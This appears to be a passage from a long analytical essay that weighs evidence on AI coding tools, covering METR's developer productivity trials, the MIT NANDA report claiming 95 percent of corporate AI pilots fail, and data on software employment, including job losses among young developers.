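A more interesting objection was that the developers hadn't learned to use the tools. Nearly all of them had used chatbots such as ChatGPT, but only 44 percent had used Cursor before. METR replied that those who had used it were slowed down about as much as the others, and that nobody clearly improved over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. Critics answered that 50 hours is little more than a week of work, and that the one developer with more experience than that was about 20 percent faster with AI. One developer is too few to settle the question. The critics may be right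 that the tools take longer to learn, but most programmers in early 2025 hadn't had that much practice either.

Others pointed out that paying developers by the hour rewards slowness. But they were paid hourly both with and without AI, so this would distort the comparison only if they dawdled more when they had AI. METR had considered paying per task but decided against it because developers might have split up their tasks or lowered their standards.

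The participants disagreed about the cause. Quentin Anthony finished tasks 38 percent faster with AI, the best result among the 16 participants. The Decoder's *AI coding can make developers slower even if they feel faster* (2025) quotes him as saying that developers call language models tools "but treat them more like a magic bullet". On this account, developers keep asking the model for a solution long after they should have written it themselves.

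Another participant maintains jsdom, a program of about a million lines that imitates much of a web browser. This developer used AI to write a large batch of tests, which took 4 hours 20 minutes instead of the estimated hour. The models didn't follow conventions used in neighbouring files, and when they finally produced several good tests in a row, they soon went wrong again. The developer didn't blame inexperience, since Cursor's agent was easy to learn, and found the repetitive work more fun with AI, though probably no faster. That enjoyment is one plausible reason why developers' sense of their speed differed from the measurements.

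The same developer wondered whether they had just been unlucky with the AI tasks. Luck is a reasonable concern with one person's nine AI tasks, because some estimates were far too high and others far too low, but it is a weaker objection to the average over all 246 tasks.

### The second trial

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, after many developers had moved to agents such as Claude Code. The trial had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and covered more than 800 tasks in 143 projects, some of which were smaller and newer than those in the first trial. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) reported that the trial had produced "an unreliable signal".

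| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Speed with AI, if the estimate is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 times |
| Late 2025, returning | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 times |
| Late 2025, new | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 times |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so these results wouldn't have proved a speedup even if the trial had been run perfectly. It wasn't, and its worst problem arose before random assignment.

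Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI would save 5 percent of the time on six of them and 60 percent on the other four, for an overall saving of 27 percent. If the developer submits all ten, the saving measured in the trial should be about 27 percent. But each submitted task has an even chance of being assigned to the group without AI, and the developer will be least willing to take that chance on the four tasks where AI helps most. If the developer leaves those four out, the measured saving falls to 5 percent.

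Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers told METR that they had held back some tasks for this reason. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. The first trial may have had a milder form of the same problem, because one participant also held back important or daunting tasks.

Developers select themselves in the same way. Someone who saves 60 percent of their time on every task loses the most by working without AI half the time, and so is the most likely to refuse to take part. METR noticed more such refusals than before. The trial then averages over the developers who remain, and AI tends to help them less.

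A third bias arose after random assignment, because some developers were less likely to finish a task without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to the group without AI. For example, a small task might take one hour either way, and a large one two hours with AI and ten without. Developers with AI finish both, in an average of 1.5 hours. If those without AI finish the small task and abandon the large one, their average is one hour, and AI appears to make work 50 percent slower even though it slowed neither task. Adjusting for the expected difficulty of each task, as METR did in the first trial, would remove part of this error.

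This assumes that developers know where AI helps, and the first trial showed that they overestimate its benefits. But they only need to rank their tasks roughly correctly, and there is some evidence that they can. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the data and estimated a speedup of 6 percent on all tasks and 12 percent on tasks where developers had expected AI to save a lot of time. Even 12 percent is a small gain, so the missing tasks must have been very different from the submitted ones if the true average was anything like a doubling of speed.

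METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so developers received less for the extra hours a task took without AI. Some of the people who refused might well have accepted at the old rate. The pay cut probably worsened the selection bias, and it makes the rise in refusals a less reliable measure of how much AI had improved.

Task times were also hard to measure when developers did other work while an agent ran. Suppose a task takes 90 minutes by hand. With an agent, it takes 30 minutes of the developer's attention and another 60 while the agent works alone. If the developer does something else during those 60 minutes, reporting 90 minutes shows no saving, while reporting 30 shows a saving of 67 percent. METR considers the times from such developers unreliable. Unlike the refusals, this problem doesn't bias the estimate in a known direction.

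A few other flaws could make AI look better than it was. Some developers chose tasks that suited agents, and saving time on such tasks may not be worth much. Others said the quality of their work differed between the two conditions. METR still thought its estimates were probably a lower bound, and that developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than in early 2025. It called the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

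METR has considered several new designs. In one, each developer would do all their tasks with AI or all of them without it. This would prevent developers from holding back particular tasks, but even more of them would refuse to join. Shorter experiments with better pay might keep more developers.

### Two misreadings of one page

Soon after the update, posts claimed that METR had found an 18 percent productivity boost. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) corrected them, noting that METR considered the data too compromised for a reliable result. The posts had used the larger of two estimates, which was based on only ten people, and ignored the 4 percent estimate from the other 47. They had also confused time saved with productivity, since an 18 percent saving in time would be a 22 percent gain in speed.

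The correction also exaggerated when it said developers were now so reliant on AI that they wouldn't work without it, since 57 developers had agreed to work without it on about half of their tasks. *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* (2026) quoted METR's sentence about "very weak evidence" and then said the gain seemed "actually pretty significant now".

A blog post in April made the opposite mistake, reporting that experienced developers were still 19 percent slower with AI. Nothing in the update supports that, since both new estimates point to a speedup and METR gave reasons to think the true speedup was larger. A skeptic could fairly have said that METR had not proved a speedup.

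*93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved*, updated in October 2026, correctly says in its summary that METR's later estimates could not establish current gains, but its title overstates this as a finding that there are none.

### Asking people instead

Because trials had become so difficult, METR also surveyed workers. Between February and April 2026 it questioned 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and doctoral students. They said that AI had multiplied their speed by 3 and the value of their work by 1.4 to 2, the range of the medians from three differently worded questions about value.

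METR asked about value because speedups can overstate how much AI helps. For example, a researcher may use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but they would never have spent a week on a dashboard that hardly mattered to the project.

METR distrusts even the lower figures because developers in the first trial overestimated AI's effect by about 40 percentage points. The survey's answers give another reason for suspicion. Respondents put their gain in March 2025, when that trial was under way, at 1.3 times. Developers in the trial believed that AI had cut their time by 20 percent, a speedup of 1.25 times, when it had actually slowed them down. The survey asked different people, and asked about value rather than speed, but it looks very much as if they overestimated AI's effect in the same way.

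METR's own staff, who knew about that illusion, reported smaller gains than any other group. They may have been more accurate or may have overcorrected. METR also examined seven people who had claimed gains of at least tenfold on two or more of the value questions. It could see the public output of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

The sample was also skewed. METR found people through GitHub, X and its staff's contacts, and only about 2 percent of those it emailed replied. Anthropic's poll of its own staff, where the median answer was fourfold, is the same kind of evidence.

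METR also used an AI judge to estimate time savings among its own staff. The judge read 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions from seven technical staff in January 2026 and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI. METR (2026) calculated that AI had reduced the time needed by a factor of 1.5 to 13. The researcher who did the work called this a soft upper bound and believed the true gain was substantially lower. The figures cover only tasks people had chosen to use AI for, presumably the ones it does best.

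### What the evidence supports in late 2026

Researchers can study AI use at companies without asking anyone to give it up. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) followed tens of thousands of engineers at Microsoft from January to April 2026. Those who took up Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI merged about 24 percent more pull requests than they would have otherwise. All of them already had older AI tools, so this is the gain from adding agents, and the full effect of AI could be larger. But the engineers chose whether to use agents, so the estimate depends on how well the researchers allowed for differences between those who did and those who didn't. The researchers also work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

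The amount of code can grow much more than the amount of finished software. Researchers at MIT and the Wharton School studied over 100,000 developers on GitHub. IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* reports that agents working alongside a developer increased lines of code by 741 percent, pull requests by 65 percent and releases by 20 percent. Lines per pull request therefore rose about fivefold (8.41/1.65). Changes like this are why METR didn't want to count output. According to *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), the same research found more new applications in software marketplaces but no matching rise in their total use.

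Code review is one reason for the difference. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) found in records from 718 firms that agents made coding more productive, but reviews took longer and reviewers sent more changes back for revision. *Vibe Coding* (2026) reports more worrying figures from a panel of 22,000 developers. Individual gains persisted, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster than the gains did.

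AI can still fail to help. In *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?*, published in October 2026, an agent did not help developers at a company finish more tasks, finish them faster or produce better solutions. Only one task went as well or better with the agent on both test days, and it consisted of highly repetitive code that the developers could specify exactly. Even when AI speeds up work, it can have drawbacks that timing doesn't measure. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) compared 54 computer science students who used either an agent or a chatbot to build a website. The agent at first helped students complete the task, but those who used it understood their code much less well.

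We can say with some confidence that by early 2026 AI agents were helping many professional programmers merge more code, roughly a quarter more at Microsoft, and that releases grew less than code did. The coding gains have very likely increased since then, because the agents are much better. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic improves its models about twice as fast as before, but this doesn't show how much the coding gains have increased, because it measured the progress of models, not the speed of programmers.

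The 19 percent slowdown was probably real for experts working on large, familiar projects with the AI of early 2025, but it is no longer a good estimate even for them. Claims that AI makes programmers three or ten times as productive still rest mainly on programmers' own reports. In the one METR trial that compared such beliefs with measured times, programmers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

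## The report that 95 percent of company AI projects fail

A month after METR's trial, skeptics got an even more quotable number when Fortune ran the headline "MIT report: 95% of generative AI pilots at companies are failing" on 18 August 2025. A pilot is a small trial a company runs before deciding whether to adopt a tool widely.

The report came from NANDA, a project that grew out of the Media Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and develops ways for AI agents to find and work with one another. Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025), in *The GenAI Divide*, reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects, interviewed people from 52 organisations and collected survey answers from 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences. One chart contains the figures behind the headline, all of them shares of organisations:

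| Stage reached | General chatbots such as ChatGPT | Custom or task-specific tools |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated | 80% | 60% |
| Piloted | 50% | 20% |
| Successfully implemented | 40% | 5% |

Out of 100 organisations, then, 80 never piloted a custom tool, 15 piloted one without success and 5 succeeded. Of the 20 that tried, 75 percent failed. The 95 percent figure counts the 80 that never tried as failures. Rob Wiblin (2026) made this correction in a podcast episode for the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. He compared the claim to saying that 95 percent of Tinder users have failing marriages when most of them have never been on a date.

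The mistake came from the report itself, not from journalists. Challapally and colleagues wrote of a "95% failure rate for enterprise AI solutions". Their summary also claims that 95 percent of organisations are getting "zero return", and that only 5 percent of integrated pilots are "extracting millions in value". The chart supports neither claim, since it has 40 percent of organisations successfully using chatbots and doesn't show how much value the pilots produced. *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (Raynovich, 2025) quotes Kevin Werbach, a Wharton School professor who read the report several times and still couldn't work out where the 95 percent came from.

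The corrected version, that a quarter of *pilots* succeeded, also goes slightly beyond the chart, which counts organisations. If ten companies ran five pilots each and three of them had one success each, 30 percent of the companies would have succeeded, but only 6 percent of the pilots (3 of 50). Fortune's headline could therefore be roughly true of pilots, though the report gives no good reason to believe it. The researchers asked each organisation how many pilots it had launched and how many were now in use at scale, but the report doesn't include the totals.

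### Two or three companies

The chart's figures come from interviews. If all 52 organisations answered, 5 percent of them is 2.6, so the famous number probably rests on two or three companies. Even if those 52 had been a random sample, three successes would be compatible with a wide range of true success rates. A standard 95 percent interval contains every rate P for which

|3/52 − P| ≤ 1.96 × √(P(1 − P)/52)

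This holds for P between about 0.02 and 0.16, so three successes out of 52 are consistent with a true rate of 2 to 16 percent. Two successes are consistent with a rate of 1 to 13 percent. According to an appendix, the researchers calculated confidence intervals "where applicable", but the report includes none.

The corrected figure is even less certain. Twenty percent of the 52 companies is about ten, and three successes out of ten are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 11 to 60 percent. A quarter is the correct reading of the chart, but it is too uncertain to quote as the success rate of custom AI in 2025.

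The sample wasn't random either, since it consisted of people willing to talk about AI at work. Challapally and colleagues acknowledged that such people might be unusually experimental or cautious. They called the chart "directionally accurate" because it relied on what individuals told them rather than on company records.

### What counted as success

The report counted a custom tool as successful if users or executives said it had a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity, profit and loss, or both. A tool that saved everyone a few minutes a day would probably fail this test, as would one that was going to pay for itself next year. The report doesn't define "marked" or "sustained".

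An appendix gives a different test, which is use beyond the pilot stage with measurable results. The researchers measured returns six months after the pilot, which they admit may be too soon for complex systems. Large companies took nine months or longer to get from a pilot to full use. A nine-month rollout that started in October 2024 would have finished in July 2025, just after the research ended, and would have looked like a failure.

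The test was also lenient because it relied on people's remarks rather than financial accounts. Someone who had championed a tool might well describe its effect as marked. But people may also have missed real benefits that were hard to measure. A head of procurement at a drug company asked the researchers how to put a number on a tool that only helped the team work faster.

Workers at more than 90 percent of the companies reported regularly using personal AI tools, such as general chatbots, for work, while only 40 percent of the companies had bought an official subscription. The 90 percent figure is a share of companies, so a company of a thousand people could be included because a handful of them used these tools. The report's chart mislabels the figure as a share of employees, but a later page puts personal use at just over 40 percent of knowledge workers.

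Challapally and colleagues gave chatbots little credit because chatbots "primarily enhance individual productivity", not profit. But they counted higher productivity as success for custom tools. If they had applied the same rule to chatbots, the claim that 95 percent of organisations got "zero return" couldn't be true.

### How the number spread

Estrada (2025) interviewed the report's lead author, Aditya Challapally, for *MIT report*, the Fortune article that made the number famous. The article still misreported the sample as 150 interviews with leaders and a survey of 350 employees. It may have mistaken the report's 153 survey answers for 150 interviews, but nothing in the report's description of its methods corresponds to the 350 employees.

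Fortune made other mistakes. It defined success as "rapid revenue acceleration", which is a much harder test than the report's. It wrote that AI tools built in-house succeeded "only one-third as often" as purchased ones, but the report's rates were about 33 and 67 percent, so in-house tools succeeded about half as often. It also reported that more than half of AI budgets went to sales and marketing, although the researchers had only asked executives how they would divide an imaginary $100.

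Other writers copied these errors. *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (Kahn, 2025) repeated the sample size and the "one-third" in the same magazine three days later. Tech.co's *MIT Finds 95% of Enterprise AI Pilots Fail to Boost Revenues* also gave the larger sample size and cited Fortune's coverage.

The report was difficult to check because the link to it led to a form asking for personal details. In *Why to be Skeptical of the MIT Report Headlines*, Sanders recalls filling in the form and getting no reply, and says the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick was still asking for a copy days later. A few journalists had the text, and Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'* (2025) quoted it at length on 19 August.

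The claim soon became broader. Sanders lists a Forbes headline saying that 95 percent of enterprise AI fails, which leaves out both "generative" and "pilots". In November, *Why your AI projects keep failing* (Walch, 2025) still attributed the figure to MIT but applied it to all "enterprise AI initiatives".

MIT's name made the number seem much more reliable than it was. Wiblin admits that he, like everyone else, called it "the MIT study" and that he pictured a peer-reviewed business school paper. The report was not peer-reviewed, and its second page describes the findings as preliminary. Only two of its four authors were MIT academics. Many people also welcomed the number. Goedecke (2025), in *Is it worrying that 95% of AI enterprise projects fail?*, called it "very exciting" for anyone already inclined to be pessimistic about AI.

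### The remedy the authors were building

Challapally and colleagues blamed the failures mainly on tools that don't remember, adapt or learn from feedback. They recommended agents that do, and named NANDA, along with protocols from Anthropic and Google, as the foundation for connecting them. They also advised companies to buy such systems rather than build their own, and warned that time to choose a supplier was running out.

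According to Wiblin, all four authors worked on AI agents. They were the MIT professor, a postdoctoral fellow, a Microsoft product manager and a startup founder. The report names NANDA as a collaborator but doesn't mention that its authors might benefit if companies followed its advice. Kahn had pointed out NANDA's incentive in the first week, but added that there was no sign of anyone skewing the results.

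The incentive matters because the evidence for the remedy is weak. People asked to rate the obstacles to wider use put unwillingness to adopt new tools first and worries about the quality of the AI's output second. Neither is obviously a lack of memory. Users did complain, in answer to another question, that AI tools didn't learn from their feedback, so the researchers didn't invent the problem, but they gave it far more weight than those ratings justify.

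The advice to buy AI tools rather than build them has similar problems. A reader commenting on a post by thezvi noticed that the report seems to use several definitions of success. If 67 percent of purchased tools and 33 percent of tools built in-house succeeded, the combined rate must lie between those numbers, yet the chart implies 25 percent. The higher rates evidently measure deployment, which is easier to achieve than a marked effect. One table labels them as shares of all deployments, in which case they wouldn't be success rates. Challapally and colleagues also warned that companies that buy may differ from companies that build, so the comparison can't show that buying causes success.

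### Did it move the Nasdaq?

The report's reputation for shaking the stock market rests on a fall in technology shares that week. The Nasdaq index, which contains many technology companies, moved as follows (the first row is worked out from the Associated Press's closing figures):

| Day | Change in the Nasdaq |
|---|---|
| Monday 18 August | almost none |
| Tuesday 19 August | −1.5% |
| Wednesday 20 August | −0.7% |
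| Friday 22 August | +1.9% |
| Whole week | −0.6% |

Estrada's article appeared before seven on Monday morning in New York, so investors had the whole trading day to react, and the index ended it seven points higher. The story could still have affected trading on Tuesday, because it took time to spread. But on Tuesday evening, Associated Press' *Wall Street falls further from its records* didn't mention the report. It cited growing criticism that shares had become too expensive, and noted that bets against Palantir, which fell 9.4 percent that day, had been rising sharply. Palantir had more than doubled since January.

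Other financial journalists did connect the report to the fall in tech stocks. The Financial Times, excerpted in Slashdot's *US Tech Stocks Hit By Concerns Over Future of AI Boom* (2025), reported that traders blamed the report for some of the declines. One trader told the paper that the story was "spooking people", according to PYMNTS's *AI Bubble Worries ‘Spooking’ Tech Investors*. Nolan (2025) wrote in Fortune's *U.S. tech stocks slide after Altman warns of ‘bubble’ in AI* that the report appeared to have sparked the selling "in part". Sam Altman had said a few days earlier that investors were overexcited about AI. Nusca (2025), in *Just don’t call it an AI bubble*, mentioned both the report and Altman's remark as explanations and added that the drop might just be "a small correction".

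By Wednesday, a strategist at the bank UBS had named the report as a possible contributor to the fall in stocks, but the Marshall Independent's *Wall Street steadies* (2025) described high stock prices as perhaps the larger factor. On Friday, the head of the US central bank hinted at lower interest rates, and the Nasdaq regained about three quarters of what it had lost since Monday, based on figures in the Associated Press's *How major US stock indexes fared Friday, 8/22/2025* (2025).

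The report probably gave some nervous investors a reason to sell. Daily prices can't show how much of the fall was due to the report rather than to Altman's remarks or worries about interest rates, and the whole fall was small. The opening section of Wiblin's transcript is titled "The AI myth that moved global markets", which overstates what is known about the report's effect.

### Checking the rebuttal

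80,000 Hours has long held that AI will transform the world and encourages people to work on reducing its dangers, so it had a motive to attack a popular argument that AI is overhyped. But Wiblin's main criticisms are correct. The headline used the wrong denominator, the sample was tiny, Fortune overstated its size, and the authors recommended the kind of technology they worked on.

Some of his other claims don't match the report:

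- He concludes that a quarter of custom applications "rapidly turn a profit". The chart counts companies, and a tool could succeed by raising productivity without earning anything.
- He says a project that merely broke even would have counted as a failure. It would have passed if users thought it had markedly raised their productivity.
- The written summary of his episode claims that over 90 percent of *staff* used tools like ChatGPT regularly. The transcript correctly refers to staff at over 90 percent of companies.
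- The summary also complains that none of this made the headlines. But Fortune (2025) gave the workers' private use of chatbots an article of its own on 19 August.
- He says the number became conventional wisdom before anyone could read the study, although some journalists were quoting from it within a day.

Wiblin also calls the 25 percent "very impressive". He later stresses how uncertain the 5 percent is, but never mentions that the 25 percent comes from the same two or three companies. His point that the pilots used much older models is stronger. The executives were describing pilots launched since January 2024, so even a perfect survey from that period would be a poor guide to what companies can do with December 2026 agents.

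### What companies get from AI

The best defence of the report is that many pilots do stall. Kahn points out that the consulting firm Capgemini found in 2023 that 88 percent of AI pilots never reached production. S&P Global found in 2025 that 42 percent of companies had abandoned most of their AI initiatives, which Kahn's article misreports as a share of pilots. The surveys measured different things, and neither figure measures returns, but they make it easy to believe that most of the companies in NANDA's chart that piloted a custom tool got little from it.

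A stalled pilot doesn't prove that the AI couldn't do the work. A German commenter on thezvi's post described finished, working systems that companies never switched on because of bureaucracy, legal worries or resistance from works councils. Such cases are still failures for an employer deciding whether to spend money, but they are weak evidence about how capable AI is.

The evidence offered against the 95 percent figure is not much better. Raynovich, whose firm Futuriom keeps a database of more than 130 companies reporting gains from AI, argued that this many successes made a 95 percent failure rate impossible. But a 95 percent failure rate among 2,600 companies would still leave 130 successes, and far more companies than that have tried AI. Raynovich conceded that Futuriom deliberately collects successes for the database. Sanders cites an April 2025 survey by the software-review site G2,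 in which most of the more than 1,000 software buyers surveyed reported positive returns. The sample was much larger than NANDA's, but the buyers were judging their own purchases.

The Microsoft study of coding agents is much sounder evidence for 2026 than any of these surveys, because it used records of work rather than opinions. It found a 24 percent rise in merged code changes, but that is a gain in output from one use of AI at one company, and the study doesn't show how much profit followed.

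Even a gain of that size could be hard to find in a company's accounts. Suppose engineers make up 5 percent of a company's costs and, generously, that 24 percent more merged changes means 24 percent more useful work. The company could then get the same work done for 1/1.24, or 81 percent, of the old engineering cost. That would save about 1 percent of its total costs, before paying for the agents, and only if it employed fewer engineers. If it kept them all and built more software, it would save nothing, and any added profit would depend on whether customers paid for the extra software.

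## Whether software jobs are disappearing

People have predicted the end of programming jobs since the 1960s. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research and later a Nobel laureate in economics, thought then that programming was more likely to disappear as an occupation than to become a powerful one, because computers would learn to program themselves. In 1965 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do.

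In the early 1980s, several companies sold products that they said could create software without programmers. The makers of The Last One, a British product released in 1981, advertised it as the last program anybody would need to buy. It asked the user questions and then wrote a program in the BASIC programming language. The consultant James Martin promoted similar tools in his book *Application Development Without Programmers*.

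The current round of predictions that programming will end began just after ChatGPT's release. In January 2023 Matt Welsh, a former Harvard professor who had founded an AI startup, published an essay called "The End of Programming". He argued that writing programs in the conventional sense was "headed for extinction", because people would train AI systems instead. In February 2024 Jensen Huang of Nvidia told a conference in Dubai that the right advice was almost the opposite of the usual call to teach every child computer science. He wanted technology so good that "nobody has to program", and recommended learning a field such as biology or farming.

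Simon's deadline passed in 1985, and people went on buying programs after The Last One. This record shows that people announce the end of programming whether or not the tools are good enough, so another announcement is very weak evidence either way about whether the end is near. If the job does disappear one day, the correct prediction will also have followed many wrong ones, so the past failures give little reason to conclude, as skeptics often do, that today's predictions are false too.

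The failure of older products such as The Last One is weak evidence about today's coding agents, which can do much more. The Last One could write only the kinds of program that its questions to the user allowed for, mostly simple ones for storing and looking up records. Coding agents have written a web browser and a C compiler, and AI now writes most of the new code at some large companies.

New programming languages, ready-made databases and free code libraries each took over work that programmers had done by hand. The number of programmers still grew, because people found more uses for software as it got cheaper. This history is a reason to doubt that software jobs are disappearing, but the argument depends on how much more software people want when the price falls, which can change.

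### One job market, opposite headlines

The job site Indeed publishes an index of US advertisements for software developers, set at 100 in February 2020, just before the pandemic. The index stood at 78.1 in October 2026, according to International Business Times Australia's *How Many US Programmer Jobs Has AI Replaced in 2026?* (2026). Whether that is a collapse or a recovery depends on the starting date:

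| Starting date | Index then | Change by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | 100 | −22% |
| 2022 peak | 233.8 | −67% |
| February 2025 | about 63 | about +24% |
| May 2025 low | 61.1 | +28% |

The figure for February 2025 is derived from a July 2026 report by Indeed Hiring Lab, Indeed's research arm. By the time of the report, software job postings had risen almost 15 percent since February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code, while job postings overall had fallen 7 percent.

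Job postings can appear to show that AI is destroying programming if the comparison starts at the 2022 peak, during an extraordinary boom, or that AI is creating jobs if it starts in the 2025 slump. February 2020 is a fairer starting point. Measured from then, software postings are still doing badly compared with postings for all jobs, which were back at about their pre-pandemic level by mid-2026.

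The choice of start date also reverses the apparent effect of AI on other jobs. From May 2022 to May 2026, job postings on Indeed fell most in the occupations most exposed to AI. From May 2025 to May 2026, postings generally rebounded most in those occupations. That may partly be because they had fallen furthest and had more room to recover.

Job openings can rise while hiring falls. *State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026) reports that engineering openings at tech companies had risen 44 percent since January 2024, while hiring of engineers had fallen 17 percent. US companies hired about 113,000 software engineers in the year to April 2026, less than half of the 239,000 at the 2022 peak. Rachitsky concludes that good engineers have become harder to hire. But the openings are worldwide and the hires are only American, so companies may be hiring more people elsewhere. Some openings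 may also not be serious. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), cites research suggesting that generative AI can lead employers to post more jobs with less intention of filling them.

Even the recovery in openings depends on which employers one counts. At the tech companies Rachitsky tracks, openings grew by only 2.5 percent in the past year and are now below their March level. Indeed's index, which covers job ads from all kinds of employers, kept rising over the summer.

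Hiring can halve without reducing the number of people employed, if fewer people leave. Bessen (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t killed software developer jobs*, counts a record 2.5 million software developers in the United States in February 2026, over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT came out. Lemire (2026), in *The data does not show mass unemployment*, finds that developers made up a larger share of the population in 2025 than in 2021, and that their average pay had risen slightly. But ADP Research, part of the country's largest payroll company, found fewer developers in January 2024 than six years earlier, and the official count for 2025 is 1.7 million. These figures are too far apart to cover the same group of people, so it's unsafe to compare a starting number from one source with a final number from another.

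The number of jobs can also be at a record high when growth has slowed seriously. *AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026), by two economists at the US Federal Reserve, studies occupations that involve a lot of programming. To separate trouble in particular industries from trouble for coders, it estimates how many coders there would be if they had stayed the same share of each industry's workers. For example, if an industry with 1,000 workers, 100 of them coders, shrinks to 900 workers, the estimate is 90 coders. If only 80 are left, something has affected coders in particular.

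After this adjustment, coder employment has grown about 3 percentage points a year more slowly since ChatGPT's release. Three years of slower growth would leave roughly 9 percent fewer coders than if the old trend had continued. The Decoder reported the study under the heading "Growth rate has nearly halved", which is consistent with Bessen's record. The method can't show that AI caused the slowdown, though. If companies had hired too many coders in 2021 and then cut back, coders' share of the workforce would also fall.

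Official projections can also be quoted in support of either side. In *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that the number of software developers will grow 10 percent from 2025 to 2035, compared with 3 percent for all occupations. But it expects the number of "computer programmers" to fall 7 percent. In its definitions, developers work out what users need and design the software, while programmers write the code, often to somebody else's specification.

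The distinction between programmers and developers fits modern jobs badly. Crane and Soto considered excluding developers from their group of coders because the official description makes them sound like planners, but found from people's own accounts of their duties that developers code a lot. There are also far fewer programmers than developers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics previously expected programmers to lose 7,200 jobs by 2034, or 6 percent, which implies there are only about 120,000 of them. A 7 percent loss would mean about 8,000 fewer jobs, while developers are projected to gain 174,700. Together, the two occupations would grow by about 9 percent.

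Bessen notes that the job title "programmer" has been in decline for decades, since long before ChatGPT, and some of the fall may be people doing similar work under a newer title. So "programmers are disappearing" is true of the occupation in the official statistics, but misleading about what is happening to people who write software.

The agency has lowered its projection for developer jobs. In July 2026, *Artificial intelligence, information technology, and employment, 2024–34* (2026) still gave the previous projection of 15.8 percent growth, which would have meant about 1.96 million developers in 2034. The new projection is 1.89 million in 2035, about 70,000 fewer than the old one gave for a year earlier. A reporter could truthfully write either that the government expects software jobs to grow three times as fast as other jobs or that it has cut its growth forecast by a third.

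### Developers in their early twenties

The strongest evidence that AI is hurting employment in software concerns the youngest workers. US employment of developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by about 20 percent, but accounts of the same research give different dates for when the fall began. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* dates it "from 2024", and International Business Times Australia repeats that date. A newsletter by Sivan, citing the Stanford paper, gives October 2022 to July 2025. The earlier date is more likely, because the research measures changes from about the time of ChatGPT's release. The date matters because AI could do very little programming in 2022.

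Brynjolfsson and colleagues used ADP payroll records through June 2026, covering between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month. They divided occupations into five groups according to how many of their tasks language models could affect. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell about 11 percent after November 2022, while employment in the other three grew about 10 percent. Employment of these young workers in the exposed jobs was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89/1.10 = 0.81), which is the study's headline figure.

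The 19 percent figure is easy to confuse with the 20 percent for developers. The 19 percent compares many occupations, including customer service, with less exposed ones, while the 20 percent compares developers alone with their own earlier numbers. The study's successive headline figures of 13, 16 and 19 percent also make the gap seem to have widened faster than it did, because the first two were calculated differently. By the newer method, the gap grew from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent in June 2026.

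Older workers in exposed jobs show no comparable gap. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which updates the figures, shows that the number of developers has fallen a lot among those aged 22 to 25 and modestly in the next age groups, but has grown among older ones. Averaging over all ages hides the fall, and charting only the youngest group makes the whole profession appear to be shrinking.

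The gap came from reduced hiring, and companies mostly didn't fire these young workers. The rate at which young workers left exposed jobs fell after 2022. When hiring slows, a group defined by age shrinks quickly because its members age out of it. Suppose a company hires 25 developers a year, all aged 22, and none of them leaves. It will have 100 developers aged 22 to 25, because each year 25 turn 26 and 25 new ones arrive. If it starts hiring 20 a year instead, it will have 80 after four years, a fall of 20 percent with no layoffs. Most of the people harmed are graduates who never got a first job, and they don't appear in any count of layoffs.

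The rise in job postings may not help junior developers much. Haldar, in *A Tale of Two Job Markets*, explains the conflict between postings and employment data by arguing that postings indicate future hiring while employment data reflect the past, so the worst may already be over. But Indeed found that senior jobs accounted for 71 percent of the increase in software postings in the year to May 2026. Many of the new jobs also require skill with AI, which more than 47 percent of software postings mentioned in April, according to *Indeed chief economist says the sectors most exposed to AI are seeing* (Burleigh, 2026).

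There is reason to suspect that AI contributed to the decline in young workers' employment. The decline was largest in occupations where people hand whole tasks to Anthropic's Claude, rather than those where they mostly work alongside it. It was also largest in the states that use Claude most, although those states may differ in other ways, such as having more technology companies. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces textbook knowledge more easily than knowledge gained from experience, and new graduates have mainly textbook knowledge. They don't claim to have measured how much of the decline AI caused.

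Other evidence suggests a smaller effect. Jobs exposed to AI tend to require degrees, and adjusting for education cuts the estimated gap between the most and least exposed jobs from 18 percentage points to 9. It isn't clear which estimate is better. If something other than AI hurt graduates, such as poor teaching during the pandemic, 9 is closer to the truth. But if AI replaces the kind of work graduates do, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect.

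The payroll sample may also overstate the gap. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap was 13 points in ADP's records but only 2 in a large official survey, and the survey's margin of error included zero. The two sources match closely, however, for professional, information and financial services, where many developers work. The comparison is a good reason not to apply the 19 percent figure to the whole economy, but a weaker reason to doubt that young developers are in trouble.

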